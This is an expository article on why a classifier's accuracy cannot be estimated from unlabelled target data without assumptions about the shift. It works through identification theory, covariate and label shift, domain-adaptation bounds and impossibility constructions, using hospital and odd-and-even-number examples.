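# Impossibility results and identifiability conditions for estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

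## What does it mean to estimate accuracy without labels?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "ill" or "healthy" for a chest scan. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label. If someone has recorded the right labels, we can find the accuracy by counting. Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating it without those labels, usually because people now use the classifier on a different population from the one on which its developers built and tested it. The problem belongs to the study of dataset shift, the part of machine learning that deals with such changes of population. It also draws on the theory of identification, which econometricians developed around 1950 to work out what they could and could not learn from data.

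Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the problem in a form that is easy to work with. A practitioner has a trained classifier f, which stays fixed throughout. There are labelled examples from the population in which the developers worked, the source, and these examples played no part in training. From the population where f is now in use, the target, there are inputs and no labels. Write p_s(x,y) for the probability of meeting input x with label y in the source, and p_t(x) for the probability of meeting input x in the target. The target has a third ingredient, p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. This is the target conditional, and nobody observes it. The practitioner wants a single number, the accuracy of f in the target:

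target accuracy = Σ_x p_t(x) · p_t(f(x)|x)

For each input x, the second factor in the formula is the share of such inputs in the target whose true label is f(x), the label the classifier gives. The first factor weights this share by how common x is in the target, and the sum runs over all inputs (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). Unlabelled data give us the first factor, so the only difficulty is finding the second.

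*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses a slightly more general quantity, the target risk, which is the average over the target of any fixed penalty for wrong predictions. If the penalty is one for an error and zero otherwise, the risk is one minus the accuracy. The paper treats f as a black box, so f may be a deep network or a language model that gives scores. A label-free estimate is any estimate of target accuracy computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, or from unlabelled data alone, for example by comparing several classifiers' predictions on the same inputs. Improving f on the target is a separate task.

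### Why the labels are missing

The obvious way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on target data is to label some examples and count its correct predictions. Garg and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and slow, especially when the target keeps changing, because each batch of labels then goes out of date.

Other labels cost little but arrive late. A mortgage may default years after the bank grants it, and a startup may take a decade to be sold or go public. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, examine what happens when analysts treat the outcomes so far as final, counting every loan that has not yet defaulted as a good one. Default classifiers trained on these provisional labels underestimate the default rates of the six youngest years of mortgages, with a median error of 59–66%. Recent loans may look safe because they are safe or because they have not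 had time to default, and their own data is not enough to determine which.

Some labels never arrive. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital does not learn the result of a test that no doctor ordered. Ulichney and Coston study this "selective labels" problem together with a change of population, because the two tend to occur together. For example, a diagnostic tool may move to a new hospital when even the old one has outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to follow up. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that in clinics, a doctor who acts on the system's recommendation may also change the outcome that would have served as the label.

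Another option is to generate substitute labels. The same review describes a scheme in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and monitors compare them with the classifier's output. The substitutes may be wrong, though, so the comparison itself needs checking. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, raises the same concern about labels taken from a reference model or from the classifier itself, but it considers label-free estimation in general a promising alternative to waiting for true labels.

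### Why source accuracy is not the answer

Developers nearly always have one accuracy figure to hand, the one from labelled source examples that they kept out of training. It estimates

source accuracy = Σ_x p_s(x) · p_s(f(x)|x)

and both factors belong to the source. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. If a tenth of the source inputs are hard, its accuracy there is 91.5%. If half the target inputs are hard, and nothing else differs, its accuracy in the target is 77.5%. The held-out figure was a correct answer about the source. Ulichney and Coston give this as the way in which a good test score can hide a failure in deployment: the model errs most in regions that the new population happens to fill.

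That is the milder case, because an analyst can see the mix of inputs and could correct for it. The 95% and the 60% may change too, and measuring them requires labels that nobody in the target has. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that developers evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly by retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. It lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs among the causes of drift. A change in demographics may alter only the mix of inputs, but a change in practice could easily alter what a given input means.

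### Estimation error and identification

A label-free accuracy estimate has two sources of error, and more data reduces only one of them, sampling error. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 400 labelled examples will typically be off by about two percentage points, and one from 40,000 by about 0.2 points. Similarly, collecting more unlabelled target inputs gives a more precise estimate of their distribution, p_t(x).

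The second kind of error would remain even with an infinite sample. To isolate it, Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them. The second goes from that distribution to the quantity of interest, and Koopmans called the difficulty in this step the "identification problem". For accuracy without labels, the first step yields estimates of p_s(x,y) and p_t(x), which more data can make as exact as one likes. The second step is to derive the target accuracy from these two distributions, and whether they determine it does not depend on sample size.

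*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that fits this case. It starts with a universe of possible situations, here all the pairs of source and target populations that one's assumptions allow. Each situation determines what an analyst with unlimited data would know (p_s(x,y) and p_t(x)) and what the analyst wants to learn (target accuracy). Target accuracy is identified, given certain data, if it has the same value in every situation in the universe that would produce those data. Two target populations that give the same available data but may differ in their labels are observationally equivalent. If the universe includes two such populations and f has a different accuracy in each, the accuracy is not identified, and no method can determine it from those data.

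Under this definition, an assumption works by ruling out situations. If the assumptions rule out enough of them, only one accuracy remains possible. Otherwise a range may remain, which can still be worth stating, and finding that range is called partial identification. Error bars are often misread because the interval that usually accompanies a label-free estimate measures only sampling error and takes the analyst's assumptions as given. It can be very narrow and still be far from the truth. Ulichney and Coston first list assumptions under which the target risk has a single value, and only then build an estimator for it. They also acknowledge that the data cannot directly test the assumption that links their two populations.

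### Kinds of shift

Most assumptions about how a population changes come from factoring the joint distribution p(x, y) in one of two ways. It can be written as p(x) · p(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of labels given the inputs, or as p(y) · p(x|y), the class proportions times the distribution of inputs within each class. Each of the two classic assumptions uses one of these factorizations, letting the first factor change and holding the second fixed.

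Under **covariate shift**, the input distribution changes but the probability of each label given the input does not, so p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x). Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban comes into force. Habits change across the population, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before. Storkey deliberately sets aside passive smoking. A ban reduces that too, so the risk at given habits might fall a little, and the shift would then not be a pure covariate shift.

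The fixed relation is useful only if the source data show it. **Overlap**, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If the ban drove smokers to a product that no one in the source data had used, the old records would contain nothing about its risk. Garg and colleagues include overlap in their statement of covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston use a somewhat stronger condition, under which no input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

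Under **label shift**, the class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example. A clinic trains a pneumonia classifier in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January, the same classifier predicts pneumonia in 5% of the week's patients. Presumably, pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Covariate shift would be a poor assumption here because p(y|x) changes when a cough that meant little in August may well mean pneumonia during an outbreak. Lipton and colleagues ask whether the classifier is still accurate, and say that the task is impossible without assumptions about the change.

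The direction of causation gives some guidance about which conditional distribution is likely to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, distinguish problems where the input causes the label from problems where the label causes the input. Their example of the first is card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Diagnosis is an example of the second, since disease produces symptoms. They allow covariate shift only in the first kind of problem and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, only in the second. The definitions above don't have this restriction, and both assumptions can hold at once. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that p(y|x) stays fixed when the input completely determines the label, even if the label causes the input.

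A **joint shift** is a change in which neither P(y | x) nor P(x | y) has to stay fixed. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) describe a data scientist whose model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, the rate of leaving has risen in some states and dropped in others. The same customer record now implies a different risk, which rules out covariate shift, and the customers who leave come from a different mix of states, which rules out label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in which both factors change "impossible to solve". Chen and colleagues make progress by restricting how many features may shift.

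Readers have to check what each author means by these names. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which the usual definition holds fixed. A milder example is *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which introduces covariate shift as the case where source and target share the same set of labels. That condition is far too weak to link one population's accuracy to the other's.

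The **importance weight**, the ratio of target to source probability, turns an assumption about the shift into a calculation. Weighting each source example by p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y) makes the weighted share of correct predictions in the source exactly equal to the target accuracy, provided the source contains every combination of input and label that the target does. An example that is twice as common in the target counts twice. But the numerator depends on the missing labels. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in source and target, so it cancels and leaves p_t(x)/p_s(x), which can be estimated from inputs alone. Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels instead and leaves p_t(y)/p_s(y), so the analyst has to infer the target's class proportions from unlabelled data. The choice of weight therefore depends on the type of shift, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution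 Shift* (2026) describes as "generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data".

### Two hospitals

In an example small enough to work by hand, a classifier examines scans for a disease. It either flags a scan (x=1) or does not (x=0), and it predicts disease exactly when it flags. Real scans hold far more information, but treating this one bit as the whole input is enough to show why accuracy is hard to estimate without labels.

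Hospital A is the source. Half of its patients are ill (y=1) and half are healthy (y=0). The classifier flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Hospital B is the target, where we know only that the classifier flags 42% of scans.

| | Flagged (x=1) | Unflagged (x=0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, ill | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hospital A, all patients | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
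| Hospital B, ill | ? | ? | ? |
| Hospital B, healthy | ? | ? | ? |
| Hospital B, all patients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In A, the classifier is right about the ill patients it flags and the healthy patients it doesn't flag, so its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.35 = 80%. The formula for accuracy gives the same figure. Of the flagged patients, 0.45/0.60 = 75% are ill, and of the unflagged patients, 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% are healthy. Weighting these percentages by the shares of patients flagged and unflagged gives 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 80%.

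For B, the same formula gives an accuracy of 0.42 × a + 0.58 × b, where a is the share of B's flagged patients who are ill and b is the share of its unflagged patients who are healthy. Even with unlimited scans from B, which would make the 42% exact, a and b would still be unknown. Overlap holds, since flagged and unflagged scans occur in both hospitals, and the ratios of the input probabilities are 0.42/0.60 = 0.7 for a flagged scan and 0.58/0.40 = 1.45 for an unflagged one. Whether those are the right weights depends on why the flag rate fell. B may have fewer ill patients. It may have the same illness at a stage that shows up less clearly on a scan, or patients whose scans look healthier but who are ill as often as patients with similar scans in A. Hospital B's administrators have the 80% from A and the 42% from their own scans, and they want to know the classifier's accuracy at B before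 they rely on it.

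## Why does every method fail without an assumption about the shift?

Hospital B's scans determine only the classifier's flag rate, which is 42%. Its accuracy there is 100% if the flagged patients are exactly the ones who are ill, and 0% if they are exactly the ones who are healthy. The scans and hospital A's records are the same in both cases, so the administrators can't use them to tell which accuracy is correct.

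Every accuracy in between is possible too. If the classifier is right for a fraction r of the flagged patients and the same fraction of the unflagged ones, its accuracy is 0.42r + 0.58r = r, and r can be anything from 0 to 1.

The same is true if each scan is recorded in more detail than one bit. Take any classifier f and any distribution of target inputs p_t(x), and suppose each input x has the label f(x) with probability r and some other label otherwise. The accuracy of f is then r, which can be any value from 0 to 1. The populations for different values of r all have the same input distribution p_t(x), so they are observationally equivalent. More detailed scans would give the administrators more information about p_t(x), but even knowing p_t(x) exactly would not determine the accuracy.

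The problem would remain even if the flag rate had not dropped. If B had flagged 60% of its scans, as A does, the natural estimate would be that accuracy was still 80%. Chen and colleagues point out that the target labels can be arbitrary even when the inputs have identical distributions, so this estimate can be arbitrarily bad. A monitoring system that compares only inputs would not detect the problem in that case.

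### The best possible worst-case error

A label-free method takes the classifier f, a source sample, some target inputs and perhaps some random numbers, and returns an estimate Â of the target accuracy. Let P₁ be the target population in which f is always right and P₀ the one in which it is always wrong, both with the same input distribution p_t(x). The source is also the same in both cases, and the random numbers are independent of the labels. Everything the method receives therefore has the same distribution under P₁ as under P₀, and so does Â.

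Under P₁ the error of the estimate is |1 − Â|, and under P₀ it is |Â|. Whatever number Â is, these two distances add up to at least 1, because 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart. Since Â has the same distribution in both cases, we can take expectations and add:

E|Â| + E|1 − Â| ≥ 1

The expected errors in the two populations add up to at least 1, so every method, randomised or not, has an expected error of at least 1/2 in one of them. Always guessing 1/2 ignores the data, but it is never off by more than 1/2 because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. No method can therefore have a lower worst-case expected error than this constant guess.

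The proof holds for any number of scans, so a larger sample does not help. Error bars do not help either. Suppose a method produces intervals that contain the true accuracy with probability at least 95% for every target population. The population might be P₁, where the accuracy is 1, or P₀, where it is 0, so the intervals must contain each of these values with probability at least 95%. They therefore contain both values, and so cover the whole range from 0 to 1, at least 90% of the time.

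The same argument applies to any two observationally equivalent populations. If the classifier's accuracy is A₁ in one and A₂ in the other, every method has an expected error of at least |A₁ − A₂|/2 in one of them. An assumption helps to the extent that it narrows this gap. If the administrators assume only that the classifier does no worse than a coin toss in B, its accuracy can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Guessing 3/4 then gives them the best worst-case error, which falls to 1/4.

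A single target label helps just as much. Suppose we pick one patient from B at random, find out whether that patient is ill, and estimate the classifier's accuracy as 75% if it was right and 25% if it was wrong. The expected error of this estimate is at most 1/4, whatever the true accuracy. It keeps shrinking with more randomly chosen labels, whatever the shift.

### When every classifier's accuracy is identified

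Most assumptions in use are stronger than "better than a coin toss" and restrict how the target conditional p_t(y|x) may differ from the source conditional p_s(y|x). Garg and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, with no assumption about the classifier, target accuracy is identified if and only if p_s(x,y), p_t(x) and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p_t(y|x).

One direction follows directly from the formula for target accuracy, Σ_x p_t(x) · p_t(f(x)|x). If only one target conditional is possible, the formula gives one value for each classifier f.

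For the other direction, suppose that two target conditionals, q and q′, are both still possible, and that they differ on inputs that actually occur in the target. There are two labels, 0 and 1. Build a classifier as follows. Wherever q gives label 1 a higher probability than q′ does, predict 1. Wherever q gives label 1 a lower probability, predict 0. Where the two agree, predict anything. At each disputed input, the classifier predicts the label that q favours more than q′ does, so it is right more often if q is the truth. Summing over inputs gives

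accuracy under q − accuracy under q′ = Σ_x p_t(x) · |q(1|x) − q′(1|x)|

The right-hand side is positive, because q and q′ differ somewhere that p_t(x) is positive. This classifier has two possible accuracies given the same data, so its accuracy is not identified. (For continuous inputs, the disputed inputs must together have positive probability.)

Garg and colleagues write out the proof for two classes, but it extends easily to more. Suppose q and q′ give the labels different probabilities at some input. Each set of probabilities sums to one, so q must give at least one label a higher probability than q′ does, and the classifier can predict that label. Their corollary is that no single method works for every kind of shift.

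### The limit of the proposition

In the proof, the classifier is chosen after q and q′ are known. The administrators of hospital B, however, already have a classifier and want to know its accuracy. Suppose their assumptions have ruled out every target population except the two below.

| Of every 100 patients in B | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ill | 38 | 26 |
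| Flagged and healthy | 4 | 16 |
| Unflagged and ill | 18 | 6 |
| Unflagged and healthy | 40 | 52 |
| Hospital's classifier is right about | 78 | 78 |
| "Everyone is ill" is right about | 56 | 32 |

Both populations have 42 flagged patients, so the scans cannot distinguish them, and the target conditional is not identified. Proposition 1 then implies that some classifier's accuracy is not identified either. Illness is more common in the first population among both flagged and unflagged patients, so the recipe in the proof gives a classifier that predicts illness for everyone. It is right for 56 patients in the first population and 32 in the second. But the classifier the hospital actually uses has an accuracy of 78% in both populations, so its accuracy is identified even though the target conditional is not.

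Estimating the accuracy of one fixed classifier requires identifying only its average probability of being right. That is a single number, whereas the target conditional has one or more numbers for every input, so different conditionals can give the same average. Assumptions about the classifier itself, such as conditions on its confidence, may therefore be enough, and Garg and colleagues hold f fixed when they develop an estimator. But fixing the classifier does not remove the need for an assumption. P₁ and P₀ above can be built for any classifier, so without an assumption its accuracy can still be anything.

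Garg and colleagues also summarise their result by saying that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor. I would read this loosely if "optimal predictor" means the classifier that gives each input its most probable label.

In both populations in the table, the optimal classifier predicts illness for flagged patients and health for unflagged ones. We therefore know the optimal classifier but not the accuracy of "everyone is ill". So finding the accuracy of every classifier can be harder than finding the best one. Finding the accuracy of one given classifier can also be easier than recovering the target conditional.

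### Earlier forms of the argument

Survey statisticians faced the same problem when some people did not respond. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953, then abandoned them because they were often very conservative. The econometrician Charles Manski revived the idea in 1989 and built a research programme on it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how such bounds work when some outcomes are missing and the data contain no information about them.

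Suppose a clinic learns the true diagnosis of 70% of its patients, and its classifier is right about 90% of those. They contribute 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percentage points to the overall accuracy. The other 30% contribute between 0 and 30 points, so the accuracy is between 63% and 93%. The width of the range equals the share of missing labels. In hospital B all the labels are missing, so the range is 0% to 100%.

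Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the procedure that developed from this work. The analyst first finds every value compatible with the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how each one shrinks the set. For label-free accuracy, the first step always gives the interval from 0 to 1, so only the added assumptions can narrow it.

In machine learning, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, posed the problem of estimating error rates from unlabelled data alone. They assumed that the analyst knows the class proportions, as a hospital might know how common a disease is. With two classes, this is enough to determine the accuracy if the classifier errs equally often in both and the classes are not equally common. If the error rates may differ, the accuracy can remain unknown. Suppose hospital B knows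 that 20% of its patients are ill, and the classifier flags 42% of them all. Let s be the share of all patients who are both ill and flagged. Then 0.42 − s are healthy and flagged, which leaves 0.38 + s healthy and unflagged. The accuracy is s + (0.38 + s) = 0.38 + 2s. Since s can be anything from 0 to 0.20, the accuracy can be anything from 38% to 78%.

Donmez and colleagues show that the quantity the data determine is the share of patients correctly called ill minus the share correctly called healthy, here s − (0.38 + s) = −0.38. Accuracy is the sum of those two shares, which can't be calculated from their difference alone.

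Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, state the same impossibility and give an example of an indistinguishable pair. A classifier learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and the only change at test time is that the two names swap meanings. The images are the same, but accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. Their method cannot detect such a swap, so they report the lowest error over all ways of matching names to classes. They state that this is the true error provided that the classifier is, on average, aligned with the correct classes.

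### What the missing labels cost

A method can protect itself against both members of an indistinguishable pair, but its predictions become less informative. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this loss for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The required guarantee is that, for each class c, the set contains c for at least a fraction 1 − α of the inputs that truly belong to c. A rule that always returns every label meets this guarantee without any target labels but is useless, so the question is how small the sets can be while still meeting it.

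The sets come from a score for each input and class, which is low when the class suits the input. A set contains every class whose score is at or below that class's threshold. Han and colleagues show that unlabelled data cannot determine the right thresholds. They pick one class c and two regions of the target inputs. Scores for c are mostly low in the low-score region, and all of them are higher by at least a fixed margin in the high-score region. They build two target populations with the same inputs. The low-score region contains the same few cases of c in both. In the first population, the high-score region contains no cases of c, so a low threshold is enough. In the second, every input in the high-score region belongs to c, so the threshold has to rise by at least the margin.

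For example, suppose the high-score region holds 20% of all inputs, the cases of c in the low-score region make up another 5%, and α is 10%. In the second population, c has 25 cases in every 100 inputs, and 20 of them are in the high-score region. The rule may miss at most 2.5 of the 25, so it must include c for at least 17.5 of those 20. A label-free rule behaves the same way in the first population, where c is never the right label in that region, so it adds a useless label to at least 17.5 of every 100 inputs. In general, even a randomised rule adds at least m(θ − α)/θ extra labels per input, where m is the high-score region's share of all inputs and θ is the share of c's cases that fall there in the second population.

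Target labels supply the missing information. Han and colleagues take labelled target examples of each class, sort their scores, and set that class's threshold high enough to cover the class with the required confidence. For K classes, getting every threshold within a tolerance ε of its smallest valid value takes on the order of log K / ε² labels per class, or K log K / ε² in total. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels. The log K factor arises because all the thresholds must be right at once. The upper bound requires that scores near each threshold are not too sparse. The matching lower bound holds at a fixed confidence level, for procedures that set the number of labels per class in advance.

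The constants also matter in practice. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the procedure needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to set a finite threshold for every class. With fewer than 74 labels for a class, it includes that class in every set, which keeps the guarantee but gives the user no information about that class. If cases are labeled in the order they arrive, rare classes push the total higher. Measuring overall accuracy takes far fewer labels, because one random sample serves all the classes together and its required size does not grow with K.

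### Are the worst cases too rare to matter?

The theorem shows which populations are possible, but it doesn't show how often each occurs. A good method could therefore still do well on the shifts that actually happen. No real hospital, for example, has a classifier that flags exactly the healthy patients. But a claim that some shifts are typical and others rare is itself an assumption about shifts, and unlabelled target data cannot test it.

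Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the administrators think B is one of two populations with the same distribution of scans. The classifier's accuracy is 80% in the first and 40% in the second, and the administrators consider the first nine times as likely. Each new scan is equally probable in both populations, so it leaves the odds at nine to one. After a million scans, the accuracy they should expect is still 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If they guess 80%, they will be off by 4 points on average if those odds are right, but by 20 points on average if the two populations are equally common.

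The odds have to come from somewhere else. Manski objects to using simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. His objection applies to choosing the simplest account of hospital B, in which its patients differ from A's in only one respect. Molinari quotes a related warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl, who in 1950 asked researchers to resist the temptation to specify a model just because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

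A better source is experience with earlier shifts for which someone collected labels. This evidence can favour one method over another. On a range of image and language benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found that their confidence-based method estimated target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods, though they add that it must fail on some shifts, as any method must. Relying on such results requires assuming that the next shift will resemble those in the benchmarks.

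Experiments by Han and colleagues give some reason for caution about that assumption. They set a separate threshold for each class using only source labels, aiming for 90% coverage, and compared this with a single shared threshold. When the inputs changed from clip art to real images, the separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. In human action recognition with data from a different sensor, coverage of the worst class was close to zero with either approach. The source thresholds alone were not enough to predict which outcome would occur.

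## Is it enough that source and target look similar?

Hospital A flags 60% of its scans and hospital B flags 42%. The two populations differ, but not wildly, and the administrators might hope that a small difference in inputs means a small difference in accuracy. Researchers in domain adaptation, who study how to train a classifier on one population so that it works well on another, turned this hope into an inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier f in a class H satisfies

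target error ≤ source error + D + λ

Error here is one minus accuracy, and H is a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all those a certain kind of network can represent. D is a distance between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs. (The paper defines its distance as twice this and halves it in the bound.) The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

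To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of f is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most D. When they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of f is therefore at most its source error plus D plus λ, since λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

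The same argument works with source and target swapped, so the accuracy of f differs between the two populations by at most D + λ. If we knew that both terms were small, source accuracy would be a good label-free estimate of target accuracy.

### What the hospitals can compute

The first term, the source error, is 20% on A's labelled records. The second term, D, needs only inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate it by training another classifier to guess which population an input came from. This classifier must be a rule that marks where two classifiers in H disagree, and D is one minus the sum of the best such rule's error rates on the two populations. With one-bit scans, the best rule guesses A for a flagged scan and B for an unflagged one. It is wrong for 40% of A's scans and 42% of B's, so D = 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

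D can be estimated because it is tied to a class H. A distance based on every possible set of inputs would be larger, and no finite sample would be enough to estimate it reliably for arbitrary distributions. For a limited class, the number of inputs needed depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Computing D can still be hard. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that distances of this kind can take exponential time to compute even for halfspaces, the classifiers that divide the inputs with one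 flat boundary.

The third term, λ, depends on the target labels. For hospital B, the bound becomes

target error ≤ 0.20 + 0.18 + λ

A one-bit input allows only four classifiers: following the flag, reversing it, calling everyone ill, or calling everyone healthy. The best has an error of 20% in A, so λ is at least 0.20 whatever is true in B. Even if every flag in B were correct, the bound would guarantee only an error of at most 58%. The source labels put a lower limit on λ, but the administrators need an upper limit, which requires target labels or an assumption.

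Feature alignment makes D small by adjusting a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in source and target. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) points out that most such methods ignore λ because it is unknown, so it is unclear how much the bound guarantees, even for methods based on it. Hospital B could recalibrate its scanner until 60% of its scans were flagged, as in A. D would then be zero, but the extra flagged patients might all be healthy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an example from Zhao and colleagues showing that a small distance and a low source error do not guarantee good performance in the target.

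### Odd and even numbers

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can do without λ, using a construction in which source and target interleave. For example, A's laboratory might record a blood test only in odd numbers and B's only in even ones. The source inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 199, all equally common and all with label 0. The target inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 198, also equally common. H is the class of thresholds.

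Two thresholds disagree on the numbers between their cut-offs. The counts of odd and even numbers in any such range differ by at most one in a hundred, so D is 0.01 and the two populations are nearly the same when compared using thresholds.

If the target labels are all 0, the threshold that always predicts 0 is right everywhere, and λ is 0. If they are all 1, a threshold that gets the first k even numbers right must get at least k − 1 odd numbers and the other 100 − k even numbers wrong. Its source and target errors add up to at least 0.99, so λ is 0.99. For the classifier that always predicts 0, the bound on target error is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, while the true errors are 0 and 1. The bound is almost exact in both cases, but the available data are the same, so we can't use them to determine which λ applies.

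Covariate shift holds under both labellings because no input occurs in both populations. This gives Theorem 2 of the paper, which states that covariate shift and a small distance between source and target are not enough to guarantee a low target error. Any learned classifier's target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Therefore, for every method and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the learned classifier has a target error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2. Yet for each labelling, some threshold makes no errors in the target.

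Theorem 1 assumes a small λ instead of a small distance. Suppose the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and label 1 above 0.99. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, interleaved with the source points there. D is then 0.99, because that interval holds 1% of the source and all of the target. If the target labels are all 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong on 2% of the source and none of the target. If they are all 0, a classifier that predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it is wrong on 1% of the source and none of the target. λ is therefore at most 0.02 under either labelling, so even a method that is given this bound cannot determine which labelling is true. Covariate shift plus a small λ is therefore not enough either.

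Under the original bound, a small distance and a small λ together are enough, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting", since it can't replace either of the other two conditions and adds nothing when both hold.

They also use this layout, without the interleaving, to test the popular remedy of reweighting source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's. Reweighting leaves only the source examples in the last hundredth, where the labels are 1, so it learns to predict 1. Ordinary training picks 0.97, the cut-off with the lowest source error, and so predicts 0 there. If the target labels are 1, reweighting gets every target input right and ordinary training gets every one wrong. If they are 0, covariate shift fails and the results are reversed. Both methods receive the same data in either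 case.

### How artificial is the construction?

A real laboratory wouldn't record only odd numbers, and a doctor would expect a reading of 100 to mean much the same as a reading of 101. But that expectation assumes that similar inputs have similar labels, which covariate shift doesn't guarantee. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) builds on the idea of comparing similar inputs. Some older bounds replace λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia show that this average has no definite value when some target inputs never occur in the source, because the source labelling rule is arbitrary there. They instead match each population's inputs with nearby ones in the other and compare the labels of each pair. Estimating their bound requires labelled data, so it can measure a shift only after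 the labels have arrived.

A second objection is that the construction lacks overlap. With overlap and unlimited source data, an analyst would eventually see labels for the even numbers too, and could use importance weights. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in the source would not change the phenomenon. If the even numbers together make up one source case in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 labelled cases will contain none of them 99% of the time. Overlap therefore removes the obstacle in principle, but may require an enormous sample. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, relate the required sample size to the number of possible inputs. They also find settings where most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually much cheaper, and where the number of labelled source examples needed depends only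 on the VC dimension.

### From learning to estimation

The theorems above concern methods that choose a classifier, whereas the administrators already have one and want to know its accuracy. The same pairs of labellings limit them too. If a classifier f is right about a fraction a of the target under one labelling, it is right about 1 − a under the opposite one. By the earlier argument, every label-free estimate has an expected error of at least half the gap,

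|a − (1 − a)|/2 = |2a − 1|/2

in one of the two cases. For a classifier that always predicts 0, a is 0 or 1 and the limit is 1/2. For one that is right about 70% or 30% of the target, it is 0.2.

The formula gives zero when a is 1/2, but a zero doesn't always make the accuracy identifiable. In the odd-and-even example, covariate shift and a small distance don't restrict the labels of the even numbers. Any f could therefore be always right or always wrong, and a method that uses both assumptions does no better in the worst case than a constant guess of 50%.

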